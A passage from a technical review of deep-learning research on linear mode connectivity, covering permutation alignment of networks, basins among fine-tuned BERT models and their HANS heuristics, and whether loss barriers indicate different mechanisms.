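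Failed searches can't refute the conjecture, because some untried reordering might still work. Ainsworth and colleagues call it essentially impossible to disprove for networks of realistic width. They also constructed by hand a set of good solutions that no reordering can connect. SGD did not produce those solutions, so they don't contradict the conjecture, but they show that a shared basin depends on training, not just on the network's design.

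### From pairs to whole runs

Suppose that one reorders network B to connect it to A, and then reorders C to connect it to A as well. Nothing guarantees that the reordered B and C are connected to each other. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, pointed out that earlier work had run these claims together, and separated them:

| Claim | What it requires |
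|---|---|
| Weak connectivity | Each pair of networks has some reordering that connects it, possibly a different one for each pair |
| Strong connectivity | Each network has a single reordering, and afterwards every pair is connected |
| Simultaneous weak connectivity | For two sequences of networks, such as two training runs, one reordering connects them at every step |

The idea that separate runs reach a single basin, once their neurons are renumbered, requires strong connectivity, but nearly all the evidence, including the results of Ainsworth and colleagues, is for the weak kind. To test strong connectivity, Sharma and colleagues aligned two networks to an unrelated third and measured the barrier between the first two. Alignment lowered the barrier, and lowered it more in wider networks, so they conjectured that strong connectivity holds when networks are wide enough. Merging many networks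 at once remains difficult. *Git Re-Basin* merges more than two by repeatedly aligning one of them to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) objects that this average may not lie in any basin, and merges the networks two at a time instead.

The result on whole runs gives stronger support to the view that the basin hardly matters. Sharma and colleagues took two runs from different initializations and found the reordering of neurons that aligned the finished networks. The same reordering also lowered the error barrier between the partly trained networks at each earlier step. A single reordering also aligned all the other networks in each network's basin with the target. The two runs therefore look like the same run with the neurons numbered differently. Ainsworth and colleagues had failed to connect networks early in training because weight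 matching relies on large weights, which appear only later. It therefore can't find the right order early, even where one exists.

Two things weaken the result. Sharma and colleagues counted networks as "essentially" connected if reordering lowered the barrier significantly, a looser standard than zero barrier. The earliest steps are also an easy test, because when two networks still perform near chance, a blend of them can't do much worse. Sharma and colleagues also found no relation between the success of weight matching and a network's stability to SGD noise. Some relation might be expected if lock-in were only the moment when the numbering of neurons becomes fixed. Kwok and colleagues later found that alignment failed even on copies with the same start.

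### Very wide networks connect without reordering

Matching works best in wide networks, and the usual explanation was that more neurons give more orders to choose from. In *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu studied the theory of two-layer networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. As the width grew, the barrier left after reordering fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent. Researchers who stopped widening their networks too soon could therefore mistake a temporary rise for a failure of the conjecture.

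Ito, Yamada and colleagues then asked whether the reordering was needed at all, in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*. They trained pairs of very wide networks independently and simply averaged the weights. These are the drops in accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points, averaged over three pairs:

| Network and data | Width | No reordering | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16× | 0.5 | 0.0 |
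| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 16× | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 16× | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 32× | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Reordering made the average worse in three of the four rows, though results varied a lot between pairs. Even a random reordering did little harm. Two of the unaligned pairs would still count as having a barrier under the 2-point margin used in the 2020 experiments, but the drop is far larger at normal width.

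The explanation is damaging to the idea that a flat line means a matching solution. In these networks only a small share of the neurons in each layer do any work, and the working neurons of the two networks hardly overlap. When one averages the weights, both networks survive side by side inside the blend. At layer ℓ, with λ as the share of network a, the output is approximately

$$f_\ell = \lambda^{\ell} f_\ell^{(a)} + (1-\lambda)^{\ell} f_\ell^{(b)}.$$

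A toy network with four hidden units gives this exactly. One version computes x with its first two units and leaves the others at zero. Another computes |x| with its last two units and leaves the first two at zero. At the midpoint, every weight is half its old value, so each unit's contribution, a product of two weights, falls to a quarter. The blend computes (x + |x|)/4, which is half the average of the two functions. On the single training example used earlier, x = 1 with the correct output 1, doubling the blend's output gives a perfect fit, so the barrier is zero even though the two networks share no working unit.

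Ito and colleagues likewise had to rescale the output before the barrier in *loss* came close to zero. Accuracy needs no such correction, since shrinking all the scores equally doesn't change which class scores highest. Their result also depends on strong weight decay. When the decay was 0.0001 instead of 0.003, large barriers returned for VGG-11 and ResNet-20.

Networks that do need reordering don't become identical after it either. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) trained 100 ResNet-20s at each of several widths on CIFAR-10, paired them up and aligned each pair with weight matching. At 16 times normal width, moving a network 10 percent of the way towards its aligned partner raised its test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. The same move without alignment lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving the same distance in a random direction had no effect. The gain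 is tiny, but it appeared in the aligned pairs at every width from 4 to 16 times normal, and it grew to about 1.5 points after Kiss and colleagues removed 95 percent of the weights. Moving towards an exact copy would have changed nothing, so the partner must have contained something useful that the network lacked.

### From a shared basin to a shared strategy

If the strongest version of the conjecture is true, every basin is a copy of every other with its neurons reordered. Each network in one basin then has a counterpart in every other basin that gives the same output for every input, so any generalization strategy available in one basin is available in all of them. Random initialization doesn't favour one order over another, so training from scratch would also reach each strategy equally often in each basin. The choice of basin would affect only the order of the neurons, as the view claims.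 A run could still commit to a strategy early, but it would do so within its basin, where instability analysis can't detect it.

Runs that reach the same basin can still learn different strategies. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned networks on photographs and on sketches, and the networks were in one basin even though they had learned to handle different pictures. Ainsworth and colleagues merged two ResNet-20s trained on opposite mixes of the CIFAR-100 classes, each seeing 80 percent of the images from one half of the classes and 20 percent from the other. After matching, the merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but combining the two networks' outputs worked better still. In slides on their paper, Entezari and colleagues say that networks must lie in one basin and also be functionally diverse for an average of their weights to be useful, so they evidently didn't think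 that networks in one basin must compute the same function.

The bigger weakness is in the premise, because nobody has shown that the basins in the 2020 experiments are reordered copies of one another. The clearest evidence of early lock-in comes from ResNet-20 at its normal width and from networks trained on ImageNet, where matching has not removed the barrier. Where it has, the networks were mostly many times wider, or the task was MNIST. Neyshabur and colleagues also have a result that suggests the basins differ. They scored how similar the features of two networks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an early block of layers on the X-ray task, two fine-tuned networks scored 0.82 and two trained from scratch scored 0.01. The score doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, so renumbering can't explain the low value. These networks had an ordinary width, though, and the conjecture is about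 wide ones.

The choice of optimizer may matter too. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a small two-layer problem in which AdamW and Muon, two methods used to train language models, reach separate regions of zero loss. Every path between the two regions, straight or curved, raises the loss. This limits how far the conjecture can extend but doesn't refute it, because the conjecture is about wide networks trained in the same way.

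If a training set contains each image as often as its mirror image, mirroring the filters of a trained convolutional network gives a second network that training was just as likely to produce. The conjecture implies that some reordering should connect the two. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) uses this kind of argument to derive a further conjecture, that most convolutional networks trained on such data come close to treating an image and its mirror image alike in every layer. This can be checked, and a network that clearly treated them differently would count against the original conjecture.

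Comparing the networks' behavior is a better test because it doesn't require searching for a neuron order. Researchers can train many networks in the same way, sort them into basins by the barriers between them, and give them a diagnostic set of test examples where different strategies give different answers. If networks consistently answer the same way within a basin but differently across basins, the basins differ in more than neuron order, since reordering neurons never changes a network's answers.

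## 2022: Fine-tuned text classifiers split into basins with different heuristics

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) investigated whether a language model learns the same grammar each time it is fine-tuned on the same data. The networks they produced were well suited to comparing strategies across basins, but no one sorted them into basins until 2022.

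### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that is very small by today's standards. BERT converts text into lists of numbers, and a small added layer, the classifier head, uses those numbers to choose a label. The copies were trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. All the copies started with the same pretrained BERT weights and differed only in the random starting weights of the head and the order of the training examples.

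The copies behaved almost identically on new MNLI examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent, and pairs of copies gave the same answer on 93.1 percent of examples on average.

The researchers then tried the copies on HANS, a diagnostic set from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. HANS targets heuristics that a model might learn in place of the rules of inference. The lexical-overlap heuristic is to answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. The constituent heuristic is to answer "entailment" whenever the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. Each of them works on some pairs and fails on others:

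| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. | The actor advised the lawyer. | yes |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. | no |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. | The judges shouted. | yes |
| Constituent | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. | no |

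A third heuristic, subsequence, lies between the two and covers any unbroken run of words. For each heuristic, HANS has 5,000 pairs on which the heuristic gives the right answer and 5,000 on which it gives the wrong one. All HANS accuracies below are for the second kind, on which a model that always follows the heuristic scores zero and guessing scores 50 percent.

These shortcuts usually give the right answer on the MNLI training set, which contains 2,158 pairs that fit the lexical-overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can classify them correctly with a second shortcut about negation. For the constituent heuristic, 1,004 pairs fit and 58 contradict it.

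The 100 copies had 5 to 55 percent accuracy on the lexical-overlap pairs, with a mean of 28 percent. On pairs that only swap subject and object, such as the pair about the doctors and the lawyer, the range was 0 to 66 percent. But the copies shared many failings. None scored above 4 percent on passives, where the mistake is to infer from "The senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers. The best copy reached only 24 percent on the constituent pairs.

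McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many local minima that training is equally likely to reach, so the random seed determines almost arbitrarily where a model ends up. They didn't examine the loss surface to check this, but they published the weights of all 100 models.

### Barriers between good and bad generalizers

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied those 100 models. They first chose the five with the highest accuracy on HANS's lexical-overlap pairs and the five with the lowest. They then measured the loss along the straight lines between these models, using ordinary MNLI validation examples rather than HANS. The best models were well connected to each other, as were the worst, but there tended to be a barrier between a good model and a bad one.

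This contradicted the expectation, based on image networks, that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint share a basin. It also seemed to provide the missing connection between the two questions about early commitment, because models in different basins also behaved differently.

The experiment differs slightly from instability analysis at step 0 because each copy started with its own random head. The barriers may therefore come from differences between the heads as well as from SGD noise.

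Differences in neuron order probably don't explain these barriers, because the models share a pretrained starting point that gives their neurons a common order. Juneja and colleagues also ran the matching methods from *Git Re-Basin* on the neurons within each attention head (a part of the network that determines which words it combines information from). They found no better order than the one the models already had, though the search may have missed one. Even if it did, a different order couldn't explain why one model gets 50 percent of the HANS pairs right and another gets 5 percent.

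Juneja and colleagues then added two more tasks. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on QQP, a set of about 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, where the task is to detect whether two questions are duplicates. The diagnostic set was PAWS-QQP, part of the dataset introduced in *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019). Its pairs share most of their words but may differ in meaning, like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They also fine-tuned 48 copies on CoLA, a collection of sentences from linguistics papers. The task is to tell acceptable sentences ("Betsy buttered the toast") from unacceptable ones ("Betsy buttered at the toast"), and the diagnostic sentences come from different papers than the training sentences.

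### The convexity gap

To sort a hundred models into basins, one needs a number for each pair that is small within a basin and large between basins. The barrier was the obvious choice, but it can miss a ridge. Suppose that the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line between two models is

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

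The loss never rises above the endpoints, so the barrier is 0. But the line has two low points with a ridge between them, and runs going downhill from opposite ends would reach different low points. This can happen with fine-tuned models because their training often stops before they reach the bottom of a basin. Juneja and colleagues saw the MNLI loss fall towards the middle of the line between two models of the same kind.

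The convexity gap is the largest barrier on any sub-segment of the line. In the notation used earlier, with $B_{\text{line}}$ now measured between two points on the line instead of its ends,

$$\text{CG}(W_1, W_2) = \max_{0 \le \beta < \gamma \le 1} B_{\text{line}}(W_\beta, W_\gamma).$$

In the example, the worst sub-segment runs from α = 0.25 to α = 0.75. The loss is 0.30 at its ends and 0.38 in its middle, so the gap is 0.08. Starting from α = 0 instead would give a smaller value, because the loss is higher there. The whole line is one of the sub-segments, so the gap is never smaller than the barrier.

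With this measure, the sorting went as follows:

1. For every pair of models, compute the loss of the blends at intervals of 0.1 along the line, on a sample of 512 validation examples, and find the convexity gap.
2. Treat the gap as a distance, so that models with a small gap between them count as close neighbours.
3. Use spectral clustering, a standard method that gives each model new coordinates in which close neighbours end up near one another, and divide the models into two clusters.
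4. Describe each model by how much nearer it is to the centre of one cluster than to the centre of the other.

None of these steps uses the diagnostic sets. The clustering output alone doesn't show that there are two basins, because a clustering method set to find two clusters will divide any collection in two. But Juneja and colleagues also drew the gaps for all pairs as a color grid, with the models ordered by diagnostic score, and saw two connected blocks on both MNLI and QQP.

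The gap is a maximum over 55 sub-segments, computed from 512 examples, so it will also pick up some noise. Juneja and colleagues therefore repeated the MNLI analysis with 256 examples. Every model stayed in its original cluster. The correlation between a model's position and its HANS lexical-overlap accuracy weakened but still had a magnitude of 0.65, compared with only 0.49 when they used the ordinary barrier.

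Juneja and colleagues also showed a weakness in defining a basin by pairs of models. They plotted the loss on planes through three models and found a small bump in the middle of the triangle, even when all three came from the same group. So every pair can be well connected while an average of all three models does somewhat worse.

Two results suggest that sharp minima were not responsible for the barriers. At a sharp minimum, small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, so any line leaving it might seem to climb a barrier. But sharpness, measured as the largest rise in loss within a tiny box around each model's weights, predicted HANS accuracy poorly. Sharp minima would also be expected to produce barriers between two models that generalized poorly, and those pairs were well connected.

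The distance between models is an alternative explanation that is harder to rule out. When Juneja and colleagues replaced the convexity gap with the straight-line distance between two models' weights, the clusters were extremely clear and again predicted the diagnostic scores. They acknowledged that distance might be the property that matters most, with the basins merely forcing the models apart. In the extreme case, there would be no separate basins, only a single round hill with every model on its rim, and the gap between two models would depend only on how far apart they were. Such a hill would give the same relation between distance and gap for all pairs, but they found that distance rose more steeply with the gap for pairs within a cluster than for pairs in different clusters. However, the two kinds of pair overlapped, and Juneja and colleagues didn't report whether the gap still predicts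 HANS accuracy among pairs at equal distances. The evidence linking a model's strategy to its location in weight space is therefore stronger than the evidence linking it to the barriers.

### How the clusters behaved

The table gives the mean scores of the two clusters on each task. F1 combines two kinds of error into one score from 0 to 1. The Matthews correlation, used for CoLA, is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

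| Test set | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, in-distribution | accuracy | 0.844 | 0.839 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | accuracy | 0.301 | 0.096 |
| QQP, in-distribution | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, in-distribution | Matthews correlation | 0.601 | 0.600 (one model) |
| CoLA, out-of-distribution | Matthews correlation | 0.537 | 0.576 (one model) |

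MNLI is the most convincing case. The clusters' scores differ by half a percentage point on ordinary examples but by 20 points on the lexical-overlap pairs. The best of the 12 models in the smaller cluster scores about 16 percent on those pairs.

Even the better cluster's models get 70 percent of the lexical-overlap pairs wrong on average, which is worse than guessing. Juneja and colleagues call models with high diagnostic scores "generalizing", but the term only means that these models follow the heuristic less strictly.

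Most of the variation lies inside the larger cluster, whose HANS accuracies have a standard deviation of 11 points. The cluster sizes, means and standard deviations imply that cluster membership accounts for about 30 percent of the variance in HANS accuracy among the 100 models. A model's exact position between the two cluster centres accounts for more than 40 percent, based on a correlation of at least 0.65, and models near the boundary behave a little like those on the other side. Even by this better measure, a model's basin leaves much of its strategy undetermined.

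HANS loss also varies within a basin. On straight lines between the weights of two bad generalizers, it fell well below its value at the ends, so that basin contains networks with lower HANS loss than any SGD found there, although lower loss didn't always mean higher accuracy. Juneja and colleagues also joined a good and a bad generalizer by a curved path with nearly constant MNLI loss, and the HANS loss rose to a peak along it. Networks with low MNLI loss can evidently behave very differently on HANS.

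The ranking reverses on the constituent pairs, where the MNLI models that do relatively well tend to belong to the smaller of the two clusters. Juneja and colleagues suggest that models in the larger cluster have learned about sentence structure, which helps with swapped subjects and objects but makes the constituent heuristic available. They think models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words and can't use a heuristic that depends on clauses.

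The account is plausible, but a strict bag-of-words heuristic would also give the wrong answer on the constituent pairs, because all the words of each hypothesis appear in its premise. No model scored above 24 percent on these pairs, so "relatively well" may not mean much. A difference only in how readily models answer "entailment" can't explain the reversal either, because it would move both scores in the same direction.

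The smaller cluster does better on the constituent pairs, which is evidence against the objection that it just contains worse models. The objection arises because its MNLI accuracy is lower, and models with better in-distribution accuracy usually do better out of distribution. Juneja and colleagues replied that the clusters are further apart on HANS. The best model in the smaller cluster is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on the lexical-overlap pairs, compared with 1.0 on MNLI. This reply is weaker than the constituent result, because the gap between the two clusters' means is smaller on HANS (1.9 standard deviations) than on MNLI (2.5).

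On QQP the objection has more force. The difference on PAWS-QQP is tiny, 0.012, and the best model in the smaller cluster is only 0.6 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean, so the two sets of scores overlap. On ordinary QQP questions the clusters don't come close to overlapping in this way. Juneja and colleagues concede that in-distribution performance tracks the QQP clusters better than PAWS-QQP does, and that the heuristic behind PAWS-QQP may not be the right description of how the basins differ. (They measured in-distribution performance and the gaps on the same validation set, which may exaggerate this.)

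Neither QQP cluster seems to handle word order well. *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) reports that 8,696 of PAWS-QQP's 12,663 pairs are non-duplicates. With that mix, calling every pair a duplicate would give an F1 of about 0.48, higher than either cluster's. The comparison is rough because Juneja and colleagues used only part of the set, where the mix may differ. But the BERT that Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned on QQP correctly classified only 14.8 percent of the non-duplicates.

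The CoLA results add little evidence. One of the 48 models accounted for all the substantial gaps, and it also had the best out-of-distribution score. Even if its isolation were unrelated to that score, it would have had a 1 in 48 chance of ranking first. Juneja and colleagues had also chosen their CoLA training script because it gave more pronounced barriers than the one they used for QQP. This single outlier is therefore a hint at most, and on CoLA the larger basin holds the models that generalize worse, the opposite of MNLI.

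### Whether longer training lets a run escape

The 12 bad generalizers on MNLI might have needed more training. To see whether runs change basins, Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gaps between all 100 QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning and tracked each model's position relative to the two clusters. Some models in the smaller cluster that lay near the boundary drifted towards the larger one, while models near the centre of either cluster moved further in. The researchers concluded that the basins trap runs, and that a model's connections to other models early in fine-tuning might predict its final heuristic.

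The drift is consistent with the lock-in seen in image classifiers, but it is weaker evidence than instability analysis. Juneja and colleagues followed each run once without training copies of it, so they couldn't test whether a different data order from the same point would have sent it to the other cluster. If the learning rate falls over the run, as it usually does in fine-tuning, models will settle wherever they are, whether or not a basin traps them. Juneja and colleagues also left the early prediction of heuristics to future work. They observed the drift on QQP, where cluster membership is least predictive of the diagnostic score, so a run trapped in a QQP basin is not clearly trapped in one strategy.

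Some evidence from MNLI suggests a model's strategy can change late in fine-tuning. Bhaskar and colleagues tracked a BERT model during fine-tuning and found, as Tu and colleagues had in 2020, that MNLI accuracy levelled off early while HANS accuracy began to rise much later. Their finished model was right on 86.7 percent of the subject-object swaps, compared with 66 percent for the best of the 100 earlier models. Those 100 models all stopped after three passes through the data, so they may differ partly in how far each had progressed. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't measure any barriers, so it's unknown whether the late improvement moves a model from one basin to another or happens within a single basin.

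They also looked for the parts of the network responsible by searching, with 12 random seeds, for small subsets of BERT's attention heads that reproduce the full model's MNLI answers. Every subset contained the same nine heads, including the subsets that followed the heuristics completely. These nine were already there just before HANS accuracy began to rise. Several of them link words that occur in both sentences, as a lexical-overlap heuristic would be expected to require. Yet removing three of the nine from the full model cut its accuracy on subject-object swaps from 86.7 to 3.6 percent, while MNLI accuracy fell by only 2.9 points. In this model, better generalization built on the heuristic and depended on it. If that is typical, a run that follows a heuristic early on hasn't necessarily committed to it.

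### RoBERTa, T5 and training the head first

Juneja and colleagues did not find clear clusters when they repeated the MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but a longer and slightly different pretraining. The fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa did much better on the lexical-overlap pairs, and the barriers between them were about as large as those between the BERTs. This makes it harder to claim as a general rule that barriers separate strategies. Longer pretraining may have made fine-tuning less likely to reach the bag-of-words solution, but the two models also differ in other ways.

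The clusters also nearly vanished when Juneja and colleagues trained only BERT's classifier head, with the rest of the network frozen, before fine-tuning everything together. In that first stage, the loss has a single basin as a function of the head's weights, so every copy starts full fine-tuning with much the same head. The gaps became much smaller, with only a slight outlier left, and the distribution of lexical-overlap scores shifted slightly.

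This suggests that the random head strongly influences which basin a BERT reaches. At the start of ordinary fine-tuning, the head's weights are arbitrary, and the first updates adjust the layers beneath it to suit them. Two other findings are consistent with this. In the CoLA experiment, where only one model left the main basin, the training script gave every copy the same head, although Juneja and colleagues think the scarcity of outliers was probably chance. And Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found that the good and bad generalizers differ mainly in the layers nearest the head. They took the ten best and ten worst of the 100 MNLI models and joined the lower layers of one to the upper layers of another, with no further training. Joining a good model to a bad one barely reduced MNLI accuracy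 unless more than three quarters of the layers came from the model that supplied the lower layers. When both models came from the same group, it hardly mattered where they were joined.

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) got different results with T5, a language model of similar age to BERT. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, they fine-tuned T5 on MNLI and found no significant drop in performance along the line between two copies, whether the copies differed in data order or in starting weights. When they froze T5 and trained only small added modules (adapters), copies whose modules started from different random weights had a clear drop between them, while copies that differed only in data order had almost none. Here too, the randomness in the newly added part mattered most. They also found that longer pretraining made fine-tuned copies better connected, which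 agrees with the RoBERTa result.

The T5 result is only weak evidence against separate basins, because Qin and colleagues ran each comparison only three times. If 12 of every 100 runs end in a second basin, as with BERT on MNLI, two runs picked at random will be in different basins 21 percent of the time. With three independent pairs, there is about a 50 percent chance that none spans both basins. Qin and colleagues also didn't test their models on HANS, so the models may have used different strategies even without a barrier between them. The image experiments also compared only a handful of pairs, so they could easily have missed a basin that only a minority of runs reach.

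BERT, RoBERTa and T5 are now old models, and no published study appears to have repeated the experiment of Juneja and colleagues on a newer language model. Such a study would sort many fine-tuned copies by their barriers and then compare them on a diagnostic set. The closest is *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space* by Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), who used versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 with 8 or 9 billion weights. For each model, they trained one adapter on a task in English and another on the same task in a second language, then tested blends of the two in the second language. Most lines were flat for language inference and question answering, but not for mathematics.

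Lee and colleagues conclude that sharing a basin correlates with generalizing across languages. But they count two adapters as connected only if both performance doesn't dip along the line between them and the English adapter does as well as the other one, so part of the correlation is true by definition. Their mathematics result rests on four combinations of model and language. Two had a real barrier between endpoints with comparable scores. In the other two, performance rose all the way from the English adapter to the other, which isn't a barrier in the usual sense. The two adapters in each comparison also had different training data, so the study can't show whether runs end up in different basins by chance alone.

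Chance during pretraining may also affect how a fine-tuned model generalizes. The original 100 BERTs all shared one pretraining run, and McCoy and colleagues guessed that repeating the pretraining would make the models vary even more. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested a similar idea on small language models that learned geometric facts about 5,175 cities. They pretrained 278 models that differed only in initialization and data order, then fine-tuned each one to compute the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world, while the out-of-distribution test mixed the two groups.

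The pretraining losses were within 5 percent of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7 to 50 percent. Yang and Park then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, with different data orders. Changing the data order made little difference to models that had generalized well or badly the first time. Only models near the dividing line varied much, similar to the QQP runs, where only models near the boundary moved. Yang and Park didn't measure barriers, so their results don't show whether the good and bad models were in different basins.

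## 2022–2024: Whether a barrier means a different mechanism

The BERT experiments linked barriers to different heuristics, but the researchers hadn't controlled which heuristic each model learned. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) did this by adding an artificial shortcut to training images, so they knew which networks had learned to rely on it. They also proposed that if a barrier remains between two networks after their neurons are matched up, the networks must be using different mechanisms. This rule doesn't cover networks with no barrier between them, and other experiments have found that such networks can still differ.

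### Mechanisms as invariances

A mechanism here is much the same thing as a generalization strategy, but with a formal test. Suppose that a few independent factors determine each image, such as the shape of the object and the background. A network is invariant to factor i if its loss stays the same, on average, when that factor takes random values:

$$L(W; D) = \mathbb{E}_a\, L(W; D_{i \leftarrow a}),$$

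where $D_{i \leftarrow a}$ is the dataset D with factor i set to the value a in every image. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same factors. A classifier that recognizes cows by their outline is invariant to the background but not to the shape. One that looks for grass is invariant to the shape but not to the background, so the two are dissimilar even if they score equally well on ordinary photographs.

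The definition is all-or-nothing, which makes it awkward for real networks. If one classifier loses 1 point of accuracy when the background changes and another loses 50, both count as "not invariant", and so as similar. Lubana and colleagues cite the BERT clusters as support for their rule, but both clusters did far worse on HANS than on MNLI, so the strict definition doesn't distinguish them on HANS.

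### What is proved and what is conjectured

The paper makes three claims about paths between networks, and the evidence for each is different:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A curved low-loss path can join networks with different mechanisms | Proof for networks with spare neurons, plus experiments |
| If no straight low-loss path joins two networks, even after reordering neurons, their mechanisms differ | Conjecture, with experiments |
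| If two mechanisms differ in complexity, no straight low-loss path joins the networks, whatever the order of neurons | Argument for one hidden layer, plus a small experiment |

The first claim follows from an earlier theorem by Simsek and colleagues. If every layer has at least one more neuron than the task needs, a continuous path of zero loss joins any two zero-loss solutions. The toy network needed a spare unit for the same reason. The theorem holds for any dataset, so it covers solutions that rely on completely different features. It assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes relu but allows close approximations to it.

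The conjecture is that a barrier between two networks implies that they have different mechanisms. An appendix presents the third claim as a proof of this in a simplified setting, but its argument is for the converse, that different mechanisms imply a barrier. Even if every pair of networks with different mechanisms had a barrier, some pairs with the same mechanism could have one too.

The argument in the appendix still helps show how a difference between networks can produce a barrier. Its network sums the outputs of relu units with equal positive weights. Suppose that for some input, one unit receives 2 in the first network and −2 in the second. It outputs 2 in the first and 0 in the second, for an average of 1. At the midpoint between the networks, it receives 0 and outputs 0. The other units can't offset this, because a relu unit's output in a blend is never higher than the weighted average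 of its outputs in the two networks. The line is therefore flat only if no unit is on in one network and off in the other for the same input. Lubana and colleagues then argue that when networks rely on attributes of different complexity, their units switch on for different shares of the inputs, so no reordering can match them. That last step is closer to a sketch, since it assumes that complexity alone determines how often a unit switches on.

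Their small experiment bears on the conjecture more directly. They made artificial data with two attributes that each predicted the label. Reading the first attribute took one threshold, while reading the second took a boundary made of several pieces. A network with 512 hidden units trained on both attributes learned to use only the simple one, and it was linearly connected to a network trained on the simple one alone. Neither was connected to a network trained on the complicated attribute. Two networks trained on the complicated attribute were connected after their neurons were matched. In this experiment, then, networks with the same mechanism had no barrier between them after matching, as the conjecture predicts.

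### Images with a built-in shortcut

Lubana and colleagues also used two larger networks, VGG-13 and ResNet-18, with three sets of altered images. In CIFAR-10, they added a 3-by-3-pixel box to each image, at a position that depended on the class. In CIFAR-100, the first digit of the class number determined the box's color and the second determined its position. In the third set, Dominoes, they joined each CIFAR-10 image to a picture of clothing from the class with the same number. They varied the share of training images that had one of these cues.

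Four versions of the test images then showed what a network relied on. One kept the cue, one removed it, one replaced it with a random cue, and one kept the cue but replaced the picture with a randomly chosen one. A network that scores well on the last version must be relying on the cue.

They first compared networks trained on images with cues and networks trained on images without them. They could join such a pair by a curve with a single bend, but not by a straight line, even after matching the neurons. The curve depended on the images used to find it. A path with high accuracy on images with cues could fail on images without them, so the networks along it didn't all use the same mechanism.

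The barriers on the straight paths don't show much about mechanisms, because ResNets of ordinary width generally have barriers between them even when they are trained the same way from different starting weights. The second experiment avoids this problem by comparing networks with a common history. Lubana and colleagues trained a network on images with cues, fine-tuned it for another 100 epochs on images without cues, and interpolated between the weights from before and after fine-tuning.

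With a small or medium learning rate, there was no barrier on images with cues, the two networks responded similarly to the altered images, and the fine-tuned network still relied on the cue. With a large learning rate, there was a barrier, and the fine-tuned network ignored the cue. A barrier also appeared, even at small learning rates, when every image in the first round of training had a cue. In that case the network had learned nothing about the pictures themselves, so it had to learn a new mechanism.

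It isn't surprising that plain fine-tuning can leave the reliance on a cue intact. Suppose a network classifies an image by its box if there is one, and uses the rest of the picture only if there isn't. None of the new images contains a box, so the network can do well on them by improving only how it uses the rest of the picture, and the fine-tuning loss is the same whether or not it would still rely on a box.

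In these experiments, barriers and changes of mechanism occurred together. But the learning rate may have caused each separately, since a large rate moves the weights further and also makes the network forget more. A harder test would be to fine-tune at the large rate on images that still had the cue. If a barrier appeared and the network still relied on the cue, that would be evidence against the conjecture.

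### Fine-tuning that builds a barrier

If a barrier implies a new mechanism, one could get rid of an unwanted mechanism by forcing a barrier to appear. Lubana and colleagues turned this idea into a method, connectivity-based fine-tuning. It needs the original network, images with the cue and a small set of clean images, and it minimizes the sum of three terms:

1. The ordinary loss on the clean images.
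2. A barrier term. At each step, the method picks a random blend of the new and original weights and pushes its loss on images with cues towards 1. If $W_1$ is the new network and $W_2$ the original, this term is $\mathbb{E}_\alpha |1 - L_{\text{cue}}(W_\alpha)|$.
3. An invariance term. For each class, the method averages the activity in the network's second-to-last layer over images with cues, does the same over clean images, and pulls the two averages together.

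They tested it on ResNet-18s trained on 47,500 images, using 2,500 clean images for fine-tuning. The table gives percent accuracy for networks that had seen the cue in 70 percent of their original training images. An ideal network would score the same in the first three columns and at chance in the last (10 percent for CIFAR-10 and 1 percent for CIFAR-100).

| Images and method | No cue | Cue | Random cue | Random picture |
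|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| CIFAR-10, full method | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
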